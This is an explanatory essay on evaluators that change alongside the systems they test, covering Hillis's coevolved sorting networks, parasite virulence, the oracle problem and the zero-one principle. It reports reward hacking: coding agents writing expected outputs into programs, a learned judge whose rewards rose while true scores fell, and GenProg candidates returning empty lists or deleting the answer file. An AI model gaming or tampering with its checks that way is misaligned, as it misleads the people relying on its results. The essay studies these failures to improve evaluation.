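# Why sorting was an easy case: evaluators that change with the system they test, and targets they cannot check

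## Tests, verdicts and evaluators that change

In software testing and machine learning, an evaluator is whatever scores a candidate solution, such as a set of tests, a human marker or a second program. Much of machine learning runs an evaluator in a loop, where an optimiser produces variants of a program or model, keeps those that score higher, and repeats the process with them. The score stands in for something the designer cares about but usually cannot measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models come to exploit their scoring, distinguish the true objective, which nobody observes, from the proxy, the only one training acts on. Developers build the proxy from human ratings, the ratings of other models or automatic checks.

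Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain software testing with a program that recognises leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years, which must be divisible by 400. Suppose an optimiser scores candidate programs on 2024 and 2000, which are leap years, and 1900, which is not. A program that returns "yes" for every year except 1900 gets a perfect score, but so does one that follows the real rule, so the score does not favour the rule over the shortcut. If the shortcut is easier to find, the optimiser will keep it. This is called overfitting, when a program passes its tests without learning the task. Far more capable systems also overfit. Wang and colleagues list coding agents that write the expected outputs of their tests straight into the program.

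The obvious remedy is to change the tests. Adding 2023 to them removes the shortcut, but another may take its place, so the tests should keep changing, preferably towards whatever the current program gets wrong. In 1990 W. Daniel Hillis did this for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put numbers in order. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (Garbus, Willkens and colleagues, 2024) describes how he evolved the networks in competition with sets of numbers called parasites. More generally, the host is the candidate solution being improved, and a parasite is a test, or a set of tests, that is rewarded when the host fails it. A moving evaluator is any test set, judge or scoring rule that changes during training in response to the system it scores.

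Much the same argument applies to language models. During training, a model's outputs drift away from the examples its developers used to build the evaluator, and a high score on these unfamiliar outputs means less. An evaluator that changes with the model could remain accurate. Wang and colleagues count this among the main defences against exploited scoring, but they warn that without some outside grounding, the model and evaluator can develop the same blind spots.

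### Where to look, and whether anything went wrong

A parasite can supply the year 2023 as a test input, but the test also needs the correct answer, which is that 2023 is not a leap year. Software engineers call the source of that answer a test oracle, and they have long found it harder to provide than the input. When Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the field in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, but none of their advances settled whether the resulting output was right.

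Some notation keeps the two jobs apart. Let x be a host and t a test. Write F(x, t) = 1 if x really fails t, and 0 if it does not. Write V(x, t) for the verdict of the checker, the procedure that decides: 1 if it reports a failure, 0 if it accepts the output. Choosing t is the job of looking. Computing V is the job of judging. An exact checker has V = F for every host and every test, and any other checker can go wrong in two ways:

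- a false pass, where F = 1 and V = 0: the output is wrong and the checker accepts it;
- a false alarm, where F = 0 and V = 1: the output is right and the checker rejects it.

Barr and colleagues call a checker sound if it never gives a false pass and complete if it never gives a false alarm. They measure both against an imaginary oracle that is always right, and concede that nobody has one outside trivial cases. The more common term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different literatures. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a wrong answer that earns a reward, which is a false pass. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a test that fails on correct code, which is a false alarm.

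Real checkers make both mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes language-model judges that give too much credit to wrong solutions, and rule-based checkers that reject right ones, often because a correct mathematical answer was written in an unexpected form.

Skill at looking for faults and skill at judging correctness can also change in opposite directions. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write five tests for a programming problem from its description alone, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. They had a set of programs known to be faulty and reference programs that supplied the right outputs, so they could measure both the share of faulty programs that the model's inputs could expose with the right outputs filled in and the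 share that its tests exposed as written. Before training, these shares were 24.06% and 12.23%. By getting expected outputs wrong, the model missed about half of the faulty programs its inputs could have exposed.

When Liang and colleagues trained the model without any reward for exposing faults, the share of fully correct tests rose from 28.59% to 47.04%. Part of this improvement came from the tests being easier, and their inputs got worse and could expose only 21.60% of the faulty programs. The tests as written still caught slightly more faults than before, 14.36%, because the gain in correct outputs outweighed the loss from weaker inputs. They never counted a test with a wrong expected output as catching a fault, because otherwise a false assertion could "manufacture an apparent kill". They could enforce that rule only because they had the reference programs.

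Mughal and Bilal reviewed published studies on language models as test oracles and asked what could be cited to defend a pass or failure. In just over half of the studies, the verdict isn't based on a specification of what the program should do. It may instead be based on the existing code, a second program, or whatever the model learned in training. Two assertions can look identical but have entirely different justifications.

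### Fuzzy targets

Here, a target is "fuzzy" when the evaluator has no exact checker for it. Targets can be fuzzy for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

The criterion may be vague. Two guests who time a best man's speech can agree that it lasted eleven minutes and still disagree about whether it was too long, and no further measurement will settle it. In such cases F itself has no single value. This happens in software more often than one might expect. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects as unreasonable the usual assumption that a system has one true standard of correct behaviour, since one engineer's or user's idea of it may differ from another's.

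In other cases, the criterion is clear but a complete check is impractical. Everyone knows what a dud match is, but the only complete test of a box is to strike every match, which uses them all up. Evaluators in this position test a sample or inspect from the outside, and accept some errors. Spending more money or time improves their verdicts, which it does not do for the speech.

The last possibility is that somebody knows the fact but the evaluator does not. Suppose a friend arrives late and blames the traffic. A glance at the road an hour earlier would have shown whether this was true, but the person answering the door can judge only how plausible the excuse sounds. An evaluator that rewards plausibility in this situation will encourage plausible excuses, whether or not they are true.

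A target can be fuzzy in several of these ways at once. Whether a long medical answer is helpful depends partly on taste, partly on facts that are hard to look up, and partly on information about the patient's circumstances that the judge doesn't have.

### A thousand tests, ten faults

The next numbers are invented. An evaluator has 1,000 tests to try on a host. Ten of them expose real faults, and the checker catches all ten. On the other 990, where the host is right, the checker raises a false alarm 2% of the time. That gives about 20 false alarms, so the evaluator collects about 30 reported failures and some 20 of them are false. Now let the host improve until one real fault is left:

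| Real faults left | False alarms | Reported failures | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 66% |
| 5 | 19.9 | 24.9 | 80% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 95% |
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |

As real faults become rarer, a larger share of the reported failures is false, even though the checker is no worse. If r is the share of tests that expose real faults, a the false-alarm rate and b the false-pass rate, the false share of reported failures is a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − b)r], which goes to 1 as r goes to 0 for any a above zero. When only one test in a thousand exposes a real fault, the checker needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, one-twentieth of the rate in the example, for half of its reports to be genuine.

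This is a nuisance for a human tester. Becker and colleagues, who generate tests for code changes at Meta, distinguish a weak catch (the test fails) from a strong catch (the test fails and should). They note that the vast majority of code changes cause no failure, so r is small from the start. They took 41 candidate catches to engineers. Eight (19.5%) were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. The engineers dismissed an unfounded report within minutes, so the exercise was worth the effort.

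In a training loop, no one dismisses false reports. The evaluator is rewarded on V, keeps the tests that produced reported failures, and generates more like them. With ten faults left, two thirds of the tests it keeps are there because of checker errors. With one left, nearly all are, so the loop is now selecting mainly for checker errors. The host can clear a genuine report by repairing the fault, but it can clear a false one only by giving the wrong answer that the checker accepts.

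The damage depends on whether the checker's errors repeat. If the checker errs at random, a test that triggered a false alarm today will probably not do so tomorrow, and its descendants inherit no advantage. The evaluator wastes effort but doesn't evolve toward any particular kind of test. If a feature of the test causes the error, the test's descendants inherit that feature. For example, a leap-year checker that omits the 400-year exception is wrong on one in 400 random years. But a parasite facing a correct host scores only on years divisible by 400, such as 1600 and 2000, so it will end up proposing only those, and the checker will be wrong every time.

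### The host's side of the same defect

The leap-year host can stop the false alarms by dropping the 400-year exception. The checker then accepts its wrong answer for 2000, which is a false pass, and the optimiser selects hosts that make this error.

This happens even when the evaluator does not change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model produces 1,000 answers to hard questions, ten of them right, and that the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. About 60 answers earn a reward, and 50 of those are wrong. If the false passes fall at random, right answers still become more common, because a right answer earns its reward every time and a wrong one only one time in twenty. But if the checker always accepts one recognisable type of wrong answer, that type earns as much as a right answer, and if it is also easier to produce, it will displace right answers.

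Changing the tests does not obviously help here, because a false pass also denies the parasite its reward. A test that should expose the fault produces V = 0 and disappears from the next generation, so the evaluator's tests move away from the fault.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that changing the tests prevents overfitting only where verdicts are reliable. Under this claim, reliable verdicts are necessary but not sufficient, so a changing evaluator that failed despite an exact checker would not refute it. Sorting meets the condition unusually well because anyone can see whether a list is in order, and the zero-one principle, a theorem, reduces the number of inputs that need checking.

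If "reliable" means exact or nearly exact, the claim is already doubtful. Rad and colleagues model a system that learns from a checker with fixed error rates a and b. The outcome depends on the sign of J = 1 − a − b, which is 1 for an exact checker and 0 for a coin toss. The share p of wrong answers changes at a rate proportional to −J p²(1 − p)²/σ, where σ is the spread of the rewards. As long as J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how long that takes. When J is negative, p grows towards 1. Their experiments, in which a small language model learned to write Python under artificial noise, showed the same switch at J = 0. A system can therefore learn from a checker that is far from exact.

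Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found something similar with a larger model. In each round, they inverted all the test results for a new random share of the problems. With up to 20% inverted, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached by clean training, though the uncertainty at 20% ranged from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better. They note that this noise does not represent persistent blind spots. When they instead used a small language model as a judge to predict the test results, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This was a single run, and the final score was still well above the untrained model's 0.487.

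None of these checkers faced a parasite that targeted its mistakes, which is the situation the claim is about. In the thousand-test example, a is 0.02 and b is 0, so J is 0.98, close to perfect, yet 95% of the late reports are false. The gap is larger for the leap-year checker. Its J is 0.995 over random years but −1 over the years a successful parasite would use, because there it rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift when model and checker develop together. The checker therefore needs to be reliable on the tests and answers that the process selects, and an error rate from a random sample can badly overstate that reliability.

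To test the claim fairly, researchers could train the same host with fixed tests and with moving ones, under a good checker and under a faulty one. They would score all the results against an outside anchor, meaning information about correctness that neither host nor evaluator can change, such as held-out answers. The claim predicts that moving tests help under the good checker and bring no lasting benefit under the faulty one. It would gain support if the evaluator's reports became increasingly false as the host improved, or if correcting the verdicts alone made a failing run succeed. It would lose support if moving tests beat fixed ones on the outside anchor while the checker kept making repeatable errors that the evaluator was free to exploit, and a few clean results of that sort would be enough to refute it. A rise in the evaluator's own score would not be evidence either way.

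## Hillis's sorting networks and their parasites

Each step in a sorting network compares the numbers at two set positions in a list and swaps them if the larger one comes first. In most sorting programs, the next comparison depends on the result of the last one. A network makes the same comparisons in the same order every time, so engineers can build it directly into a circuit.

Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on evolving two populations against each other, gives a network that sorts any four numbers in five steps. It compares positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3 again. Starting from 4, 9, 8, 2, the first step produces 4, 8, 9, 2 and the second 2, 8, 9, 4. The third changes nothing, the fourth produces 2, 8, 4, 9, and the last swaps the 8 and the 4 to produce 2, 4, 8, 9. Without the last step, the network would still sort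 16 of the 24 possible orderings of four numbers. A faulty network can therefore pass most of its tests, and the rarer its failures are, the more tests it takes to find one.

Every exchange adds to the size of the circuit, so designers want as few as possible. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, traces the record for lists of 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method that needed 65 exchanges and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, reduced this to 63, which many people again took for the limit. Shapiro reached 62 in 1969, and Green reached 60 later that year. Green's network was still the best known when Sergeev (2018), in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*, proposed an explanation of its structure. A smaller network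 may exist, since the proven lower bound is only 55 exchanges.

### Evolution without parasites

Hillis worked at Thinking Machines Corporation, whose Connection Machine had 65,536 processors running in parallel. He wanted to know whether simulated evolution could find good networks for sorting 16 numbers. He searched among short networks, most of which don't sort, for the ones that come closest to sorting. He didn't start with working networks and look for shorter ones, because almost any random change to a working network breaks it.

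Each individual carried 15 pairs of chromosomes, and each chromosome encoded four exchanges, so the genome had 60 positions with two copies of each. If the two copies agreed, the network got that one exchange, and if they differed, it got both. A network could therefore have from 60 to 120 exchanges, and it became shorter as more of its copies matched. Hillis allowed the extra length because trimming a slightly long network that works may be easier than repairing a short one that doesn't. He set the minimum at 60 so that a fully matched genome would produce a network the same length as Green's.

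Most of the best networks for 16 numbers begin with the same 32 exchanges, so Hillis wrote these into both copies of every genome in the initial population and filled the remaining places at random. Human designers had therefore supplied more than half of a 60-exchange network, and evolution had to find the other 28 exchanges.

The population was 65,536 networks on a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. In each generation the computer tested every network on a random sample of inputs and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. Only the better-scoring half could breed. For each pair of chromosomes in a surviving network, the program picked a random cutting point and joined the front of one chromosome to the back of the other. This produced a single set of 15 chromosomes, in which the program mutated about one site in a thousand. Each network then exchanged sets with a nearby mate,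 and their offspring replaced them. Because mating was local, different regions of the grid could develop different designs.

These runs lasted up to 5,000 generations, but most of the progress came early. Typically one good design, or a few with equal scores, spread through most of the population. Where two designs met, their offspring didn't work, and the population usually stopped improving once these borders between designs had formed. The best network had 65 exchanges, which only matched Bose and Nelson's 1962 result.

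### What the parasites added

Hillis saw two problems in these runs. First, populations got stuck at local optima, reasonable designs from which any route to a better one led through worse ones. Second, the tests became too easy. After a few generations almost every viable network passed almost every test, so the scores were little help in identifying the better networks. Suppose one network fails on 1% of all inputs and another on 2%, and each faces 15 random tests. The first gets a perfect score 86% of the time and the second 74% of the time, so in nearly two thirds of such comparisons both are perfect and selection cannot favor the better one.

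He tried three remedies: changing the tests over time, using different tests in different parts of the grid, and letting the tests evolve. He describes only the last in detail, because it gave the most interesting results. A second population lived on the same grid and evolved by the same cycle of selection, recombination and mutation. Each member, or parasite, was a group of 10 to 20 test cases. Each network took the tests of the parasite at its own site, and the parasite's score was the number of tests the network failed. Detecting a failure takes almost no computation, since the output is either in order or it isn't. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) trace the use of "hosts" and "parasites" for two such populations to Hillis's paper.

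With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges. That beat Shapiro's 62 and fell one short of Green's 60. (Some later accounts, Cartlidge's among them, put the result without parasites at 64, but Hillis gives 65 in both his text and his table.)

Hillis gives two reasons for the gain, one for each of his two problems. The first is that when a large group of networks shares a flaw, any parasite whose tests expose that flaw scores well and multiplies. The shared design then loses its advantage, and rarer designs can spread. He compares the result to waves of epidemic and immunity, which keep the population from settling on one imperfect design. The second is that parasites score nothing for tests that nearly every network passes, so those tests die out. This makes 10 or 20 tests per network enough, and each generation takes less computing time.

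Both reasons concern optimisation, not networks gaming their tests. In the runs without parasites, the score estimated what Hillis wanted to improve, the share of inputs that a network sorts. He complained that the search got stuck and that the tests wasted computation. The leap-year program that answers "yes" for every year except 1900 has a different defect, because it gets a perfect score despite behaving incorrectly. Using parasites against that kind of shortcut is a natural extension of his method, but his experiment didn't test it.

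The paper is weak evidence even about optimisation. The figures 65 and 61 are the best results Hillis had obtained, and he doesn't report how many runs produced them or how the other runs turned out. He writes that the runs with parasites were "consistently better and faster", but gives no averages. Some runs with parasites continued for tens of thousands of generations, against at most 5,000 without. The comparison may still have been fair, since each generation with parasites took less computation and the populations without them had usually got stuck after a few hundred generations, but he doesn't compare runs that used equal amounts of computation.

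The larger gap is that Hillis left out the two remedies he had tried. If tests that merely changed over time had done as well as tests that evolved, the gain would have come from variety, and rewarding the parasites for causing failures would have been unnecessary. His paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether this was so. He called the results preliminary, which seems right. They show that the method can produce a very good network when half the design is supplied in advance, but not how often it does so or which part of the method is responsible.

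### Parasites that are too strong

Rewarding tests for causing failures can also go wrong. If the parasites become so good that every network fails every test, all the networks score zero, and choosing the better half means choosing at random, even though every verdict is correct. Researchers call this disengagement. It also happens when every network passes every test.

A disengaged population keeps mutating, and most changes to a good solution make it worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) warn in *Caring versus Sharing* that populations close to the optimum are likely to degenerate while disengaged.

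The year before, Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, had produced the effect in a deliberately simple game. Each of 25 hosts was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones won. Each of the 25 parasites had two strings and counted a one at any position where either string had one. A random host therefore had about 50 ones and a random parasite about 75. In a typical run, both sides improved quickly at first. But from about generation 75 to generation 450, the parasites won every contest, and both populations slid back towards 50 and 75. When the parasites had three strings each, the contests became one-sided immediately and stayed that way. Judging a contest only required counting ones, so wrong verdicts could not have caused the effect.

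Their remedy was to give a parasite the highest score when its hosts won 25% of their contests, rather than when they won none. They called this reduced virulence, after diseases such as the common cold, which spread best when the patient is well enough to go out and meet people. In the simple game, it kept the two populations in contact even when the parasites had three strings.

Cartlidge's thesis makes virulence adjustable. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the score of the most successful parasite. Its reward is then

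f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

which is highest at x = λ. At λ = 1, or maximum virulence, the most successful parasite earns the most, as in Hillis's experiment. At λ = 0.5, which Cartlidge calls null virulence, a parasite does best with half the top score, and the top scorer earns nothing at all. Moderate virulence lies between the two.

Both works then cover sorting networks for lists of 13 numbers. The networks had 45 exchanges, the fewest known to be enough, and each parasite carried 40 lists. The experimenters regularly tested the best network on every input needed to determine what share it could sort. Selection never used that result, so it provided an independent measure. In the 2002 experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock ran each condition 30 times with populations of 25, 50 and 100. Moderate virulence clearly beat maximum virulence at a population of 25, and its advantage shrank as the population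 grew.

They expected this pattern if disengagement was the cause, because 25 networks are more likely than 100 to all fail by chance. But they hadn't measured disengagement directly in the sorting runs, and they described the results as suggestive and "certainly not conclusive". A smaller advantage in larger populations could have other explanations.

The thesis repeats the experiment with populations of 25, 49, 100 and 225, again with 30 runs per condition, and adds a control that Hillis's paper lacks. The control's parasites were random lists, drawn afresh instead of inherited, so the tests changed without adapting to the networks. When networks and parasites were paired at random, maximum virulence did no better than this control until the population reached 100. Moderate and null virulence did significantly better than both maximum virulence and the control, especially in small populations.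 Cartlidge also looked through individual runs at maximum virulence and reports finding long periods of disengagement.

So in small populations, even with an exact checker, the standard reward for causing failures gave no benefit beyond that of varying the tests at random. A gentler reward did, so adapting the tests was worthwhile once the parasites stopped winning every time.

Hillis's parasites may still have contributed something, because his experiment differed from Cartlidge's in three ways, each of which could have kept hosts and parasites better matched. His population was almost 300 times larger than Cartlidge's largest, his networks reproduced sexually, and they all began with 32 good exchanges, whereas Cartlidge's began at random. The effect of the grid is harder to explain. When Cartlidge put his populations on a grid, as Hillis had, moderate and null virulence beat maximum virulence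 at every population size. He suggests that the same lines of hosts and parasites kept meeting there, so the parasites could specialise in their neighbours' weaknesses. Hillis thought the grid helped because it preserved different designs. Both effects may be real, but neither experiment separates them.

Weaker parasites also have a drawback. In a version of the ones-counting game, Cartlidge prevented disengagement by making the hosts an exact copy of the parasites in every generation. The populations then averaged 99.1% ones at maximum virulence, 94.8% at moderate and 75.1% at null. Hard tests give better results as long as the hosts can still pass some of them. A later abstract, *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence to combat coevolutionary disengagement* (2008), reports that with small populations in the ordinary game, maximum virulence was never the best setting, even when neither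 side had a built-in advantage. It does not establish whether this holds elsewhere.

The best setting may change during a run, so Cartlidge also tried adjusting λ automatically. His program measured the spread of the scores and made the parasites gentler when too many scores were the same. This worked well in the ones-counting game, where it reached about 99% under the same forced contact. On sorting networks it did no better than a fixed moderate or null setting, and he had no firm explanation why.

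### A comparison with a hundred runs on each side

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell report repeated runs, which Hillis didn't, though for a different problem. Their hosts were rules for a cellular automaton made of 149 cells in a ring. Each cell held 0 or 1, and all the cells updated at once. A cell's next value depended on its own value and those of three neighbours on each side. After 320 updates, every cell was supposed to hold whichever value most cells had held at the start.

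This task is hard because each cell responds only to its neighbours but has to contribute to a decision about the whole row. The answer is easy to check by counting the ones in the starting row, and there can be no tie because the number of cells, 149, is odd.

Evolution tends to find three kinds of solution in turn. A default rule turns every row into all zeros, or every row into all ones, and is right about half the time. A block-expanding rule usually gives one answer, but if the row contains a long enough run of the opposite value, it spreads that value across the row. Long runs of ones are more common in rows with many ones, so this works for 55% to 72% of difficult rows. Particle rules use moving patterns to carry information along the row and score 72% or more. The best one known at the time scored 86%.

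Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 rules and 900 starting rows on a 30-by-30 grid. In each generation they tested each rule on nine starting rows, the one at its own site and those at the eight sites around it. In one version the starting rows evolved as parasites, and in the other the program drew new random rows every generation. They ran each version 100 times for 5,000 generations, with the same number of tests. A particle rule appeared in 86 of the runs with evolving rows and in only two of the runs with random rows.

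This is much stronger evidence than Hillis's 61 against 65. It also fills one of the gaps in his paper, because the comparison tests changed in every generation too, and changing them at random was not enough here. The comparison's success rate of two in 100 may make the parasites look somewhat better than they are, because earlier studies of this problem, with and without evolving tests, had success rates between 0% and 40%. The random rows also covered every proportion of ones equally, so many of them had an obvious majority and were easy to classify. Even so, 86% is more than twice the highest rate in that range. Two other earlier studies had reported very high success rates, but they used far more computing.

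The evolving rows succeeded partly by exploiting the block-expanding rules. A row with mostly zeros could contain one long block of ones, which such a rule would spread until it gave the wrong answer. While block-expanding rules led the population, these deceptive blocks became much more common than expected by chance. Only rules that used a better method could avoid the error. Hillis had proposed this kind of escape from a local optimum, and Pagie and Mitchell were able to observe it.

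A third version removed the blocks to test how much they mattered. The parasites inherited only the proportion of ones, and the program generated a new random row with that proportion each time. The tests could still become harder as the rules improved, but they could no longer evolve specific patterns. Particle rules appeared in 23 of 100 runs. Adjusting the difficulty therefore accounts for some of the improvement over two runs, and most of the rest seems to depend on tests that target a specific weakness.

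In this experiment, too, a parasite's reward depended on more than whether it caused a failure. A starting row that defeated its rule earned more when its majority was lopsided, and so easier to recognise. Pagie and Mitchell used this reward to keep the tests from becoming too hard for the rules, and Cartlidge counts it as a form of reduced virulence. Without such measures, earlier experiments on the same problem tended to cycle. The starting rows would become mostly ones, rules that always answered "one" would take over, the rows would switch to mostly zeros, and the rules would switch after them. The rules never got better than guessing, even though every answer was scored correctly.

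Pagie and Mitchell tested the rules from successful runs on fresh random rows with close to equal numbers of zeros and ones, the hardest kind. The best particle rules averaged 0.76 when they had evolved against complete rows, and 0.80 when only the proportion of ones could evolve. Evolving against complete rows produced good rules nearly four times as often, but they were slightly worse, probably because the parasites had filled the training tests with unusual patterns and the rules had adapted to those patterns in ways that made them less accurate on ordinary rows. Part of the difference could also come from comparing 86 successful runs with 23, since the runs that succeeded under the less effective method may have been unusually good.

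If their explanation is right, an exact checker doesn't protect a host from overfitting to its parasites. Each failure the parasites expose is real, but together those failures can still be a poor sample of the inputs that matter. Hillis could check for this by running his networks on every input that matters. The density problem has 2¹⁴⁹ possible rows, so Pagie and Mitchell had to draw a separate random sample to discover that the rules had lost some generality.

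## Why a sorting failure is easy to judge

Hillis called sorting networks "relatively easy to test", and a single output is easy to judge. It takes one pass along the list to compare each number with the next, or 15 comparisons for 16 numbers. Certifying a network is harder because it means showing that the network will never produce a bad output, and there is no limit to the number of lists it might receive.

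Under the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every other list too. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists of length 16, so a 16-input network that sorts all of them is correct. Trying every ordering of 16 different numbers would take about 21 trillion tests.

### Why zeros and ones are enough

A sorting network has a wire for each position in the list and a comparator for each compare-and-swap step. One such network has four wires and the comparators (1,2), (3,4), (1,3) and (2,4), in that order. Given the list 4, 9, 8, 2, the first two comparators produce 4, 9, 2, 8. The third produces 2, 9, 4, 8, and the fourth produces 2, 8, 4, 9. The 8 comes before the 4, so the network has failed.

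If we replace every number in the input that is 8 or more with a 1 and every smaller number with a 0, the list 4, 9, 8, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, 0. The network turns this into 0, 1, 0, 1, which is the earlier output, 2, 8, 4, 9, with the same replacements.

The two outputs have to match. A comparator puts the smaller of two numbers first, and the replacement never reverses their order. If it makes them equal, swapping them changes nothing. Each comparator therefore treats the zeros and ones just as it treated the original numbers, and the misplaced 8 and 4 become a misplaced 1 and 0. The same argument works for any network and any list. If a larger number comes out ahead of a smaller one, we can replace every number at least as large as the larger one with a 1 and the rest with 0s, and the network will fail on the new list too. So a network that fails on some list must also fail on a list of zeros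 and ones.

The principle can show whether a network ever fails, but not how often. This network fails on four of the 16 lists of zeros and ones, and on 16 of the 24 orderings of four different numbers. Hillis scored networks by the share of test lists they sorted correctly, which depends on the kind of list used.

### Four failures in sixteen

The four failing lists are 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010, which all have a single 1 in each half. The first two comparators turn all of them into 0101. The third then compares two zeros and the fourth compares two ones, so 0101 comes out unchanged. Adding the comparator (2,3) at the end turns it into 0011 and repairs the network. In *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, Parberry explains that the first layer of the five-comparator design orders the two pairs, the second finds the smallest and largest numbers, and the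 third puts the middle two in order.

Suppose an evaluator tests the unrepaired network on four different lists drawn at random from the 16. The probability that it misses all four failures is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.27.

So 27% of the time, the faulty network gets the same perfect score as the repaired one. With eight random lists, this happens about 4% of the time. The evaluator needs 13 lists to be certain of finding a failure, while a parasite that already carries 0101 needs only one.

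Some of those random tests are useless. A comparator leaves a sorted list unchanged, so no network can fail on 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 or 1111. Drawing the four tests from the other 11 lists cuts the chance of missing every failure to 11%. A network with n wires has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible unsorted inputs of zeros and ones, which is 65,519 for 16 wires.

A complete set of zero-one tests must include all of these. Parberry points out that for every unsorted list, there is a network that sorts all the others and fails only on that one. Twenty random tests would catch such a 16-wire network about three times in 10,000. These networks are a worst case, since they may need many more comparators than Hillis allowed, but they show that a perfect score on a random sample can be very weak evidence that a network sorts every list.

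### Finding a failure and recognising one

A modern computer can run one 16-wire network on all 65,536 lists almost instantly. Doing this for every network in Hillis's population would have taken about 4.3 billion runs per generation. His parasites carried 10 to 20 tests each, which reduced the total to about a million. For larger networks, fully testing even one becomes impractical. A 32-wire network has 4.3 billion lists to test, and a 64-wire network would take about 585 years at a billion lists a second.

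Parberry's main result makes it unlikely that any general method of checking a network is fast, even one that avoids running every list. He asks whether a given network has an input that it does not sort. A failing input proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input, which takes one step per comparator. Problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind make up the class NP. Parberry shows that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers have looked for such a method for decades without success, and most believe that none exists.

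Parberry's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses with three variables each, and every variable appears in exactly three clauses. A solution sets some variables to true so that each clause contains exactly one true variable. Parberry gives each variable five wires. Three carry copies of it to the clauses where it appears, and the other two let the network detect copies that disagree. The finished network sorts every input except those that encode a solution, so it is a correct sorting network if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Certifying the network is therefore as hard as proving that no solution exists.

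The result holds even for networks that are almost as fast as possible, so the difficulty isn't limited to inefficient designs. But it is about networks in general, as the number of wires grows. A network built by a known method, such as Batcher's, comes with a proof that the method works, while an evolved network comes with no such proof.

Anyone can check a claim that a network is faulty if it comes with a failing list, but as far as anyone knows, no comparably short kind of proof works for every correct network. Hillis's parasites searched for failing lists, and they could never be rewarded for a false report because V(x, t) = F(x, t) for every network and every list. A parasite that found no failing list had not proved the network correct, since its few tests were an incomplete sample. Changing the tests is a good way to deal with an incomplete sample, but it doesn't help if the checker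 looks for the wrong thing.

### The program that returned an empty list

Hillis's checker tested only whether the output was in order. That was enough because a comparator can only swap two numbers or leave them where they are, so a network's output is always a rearrangement of its input. If the output is in order, it is correct. An ordinary program can also drop or invent numbers, so checking the order of its output would not be enough.

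GenProg is a system that evolves changes to a faulty program until it passes its tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes how researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version always returned an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, also reports the case and explains that the empty list passed because the test did not count it as out of order.

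The story is an anecdote, and GenProg's developers contributed to both accounts. How often it happened matters little, though, because a checker that tests only order will accept an empty list whatever the input. No parasite could therefore have exposed this program with harder lists. Weimer adds that more tests led to a better repair, so at least one of them must have checked something besides order.

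Better inputs could have exposed the fault in another of his examples. GenProg had to repair a security hole in a small web server, where a malicious POST request (the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form) let an attacker take control. The other five tests only requested ordinary pages. GenProg passed every test by removing support for POST requests, and adding a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair. An evolving test population might have found that sixth input. One of the 19 repair systems in Weimer's survey, CASC, did evolve tests alongside programs. The sixth input would have been useful only with a checker that could recognise a correct reply to it.

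The program may also be able to interfere with the checker. In other GenProg experiments, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and one candidate program deleted the file. Because of how the test was written, it then gave a perfect score to that program and, according to Lehman and colleagues, to all the others in its population. A sorting network could not have done this because it can only change the order of its numbers.

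Weimer suggests asking whether any given test could be passed by a program that is empty, runs forever, or always crashes. He had reason to include crashes, because GenProg once exploited a mismatch between two pieces of testing software that caused a crash to count as a pass. These questions are all about the checker, and answering them requires no new test inputs.

GenProg wasn't a failure overall. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), its developers argue that it showed a computer could generate useful patches for real programs. Lehman and colleagues report that in the cases of exploited scoring, researchers eventually obtained working repairs by correcting the score or forbidding certain behaviour. This gives some support to the claim that bad verdicts were responsible, since better verdicts helped. But the tests in these cases did not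 evolve, so they provide little evidence of how much a changing evaluator would have added.

### Checking the whole answer

A proper check on a sorting program tests that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second condition rules out answering 3, 1, 2 with an empty list or with 1, 2, 2.

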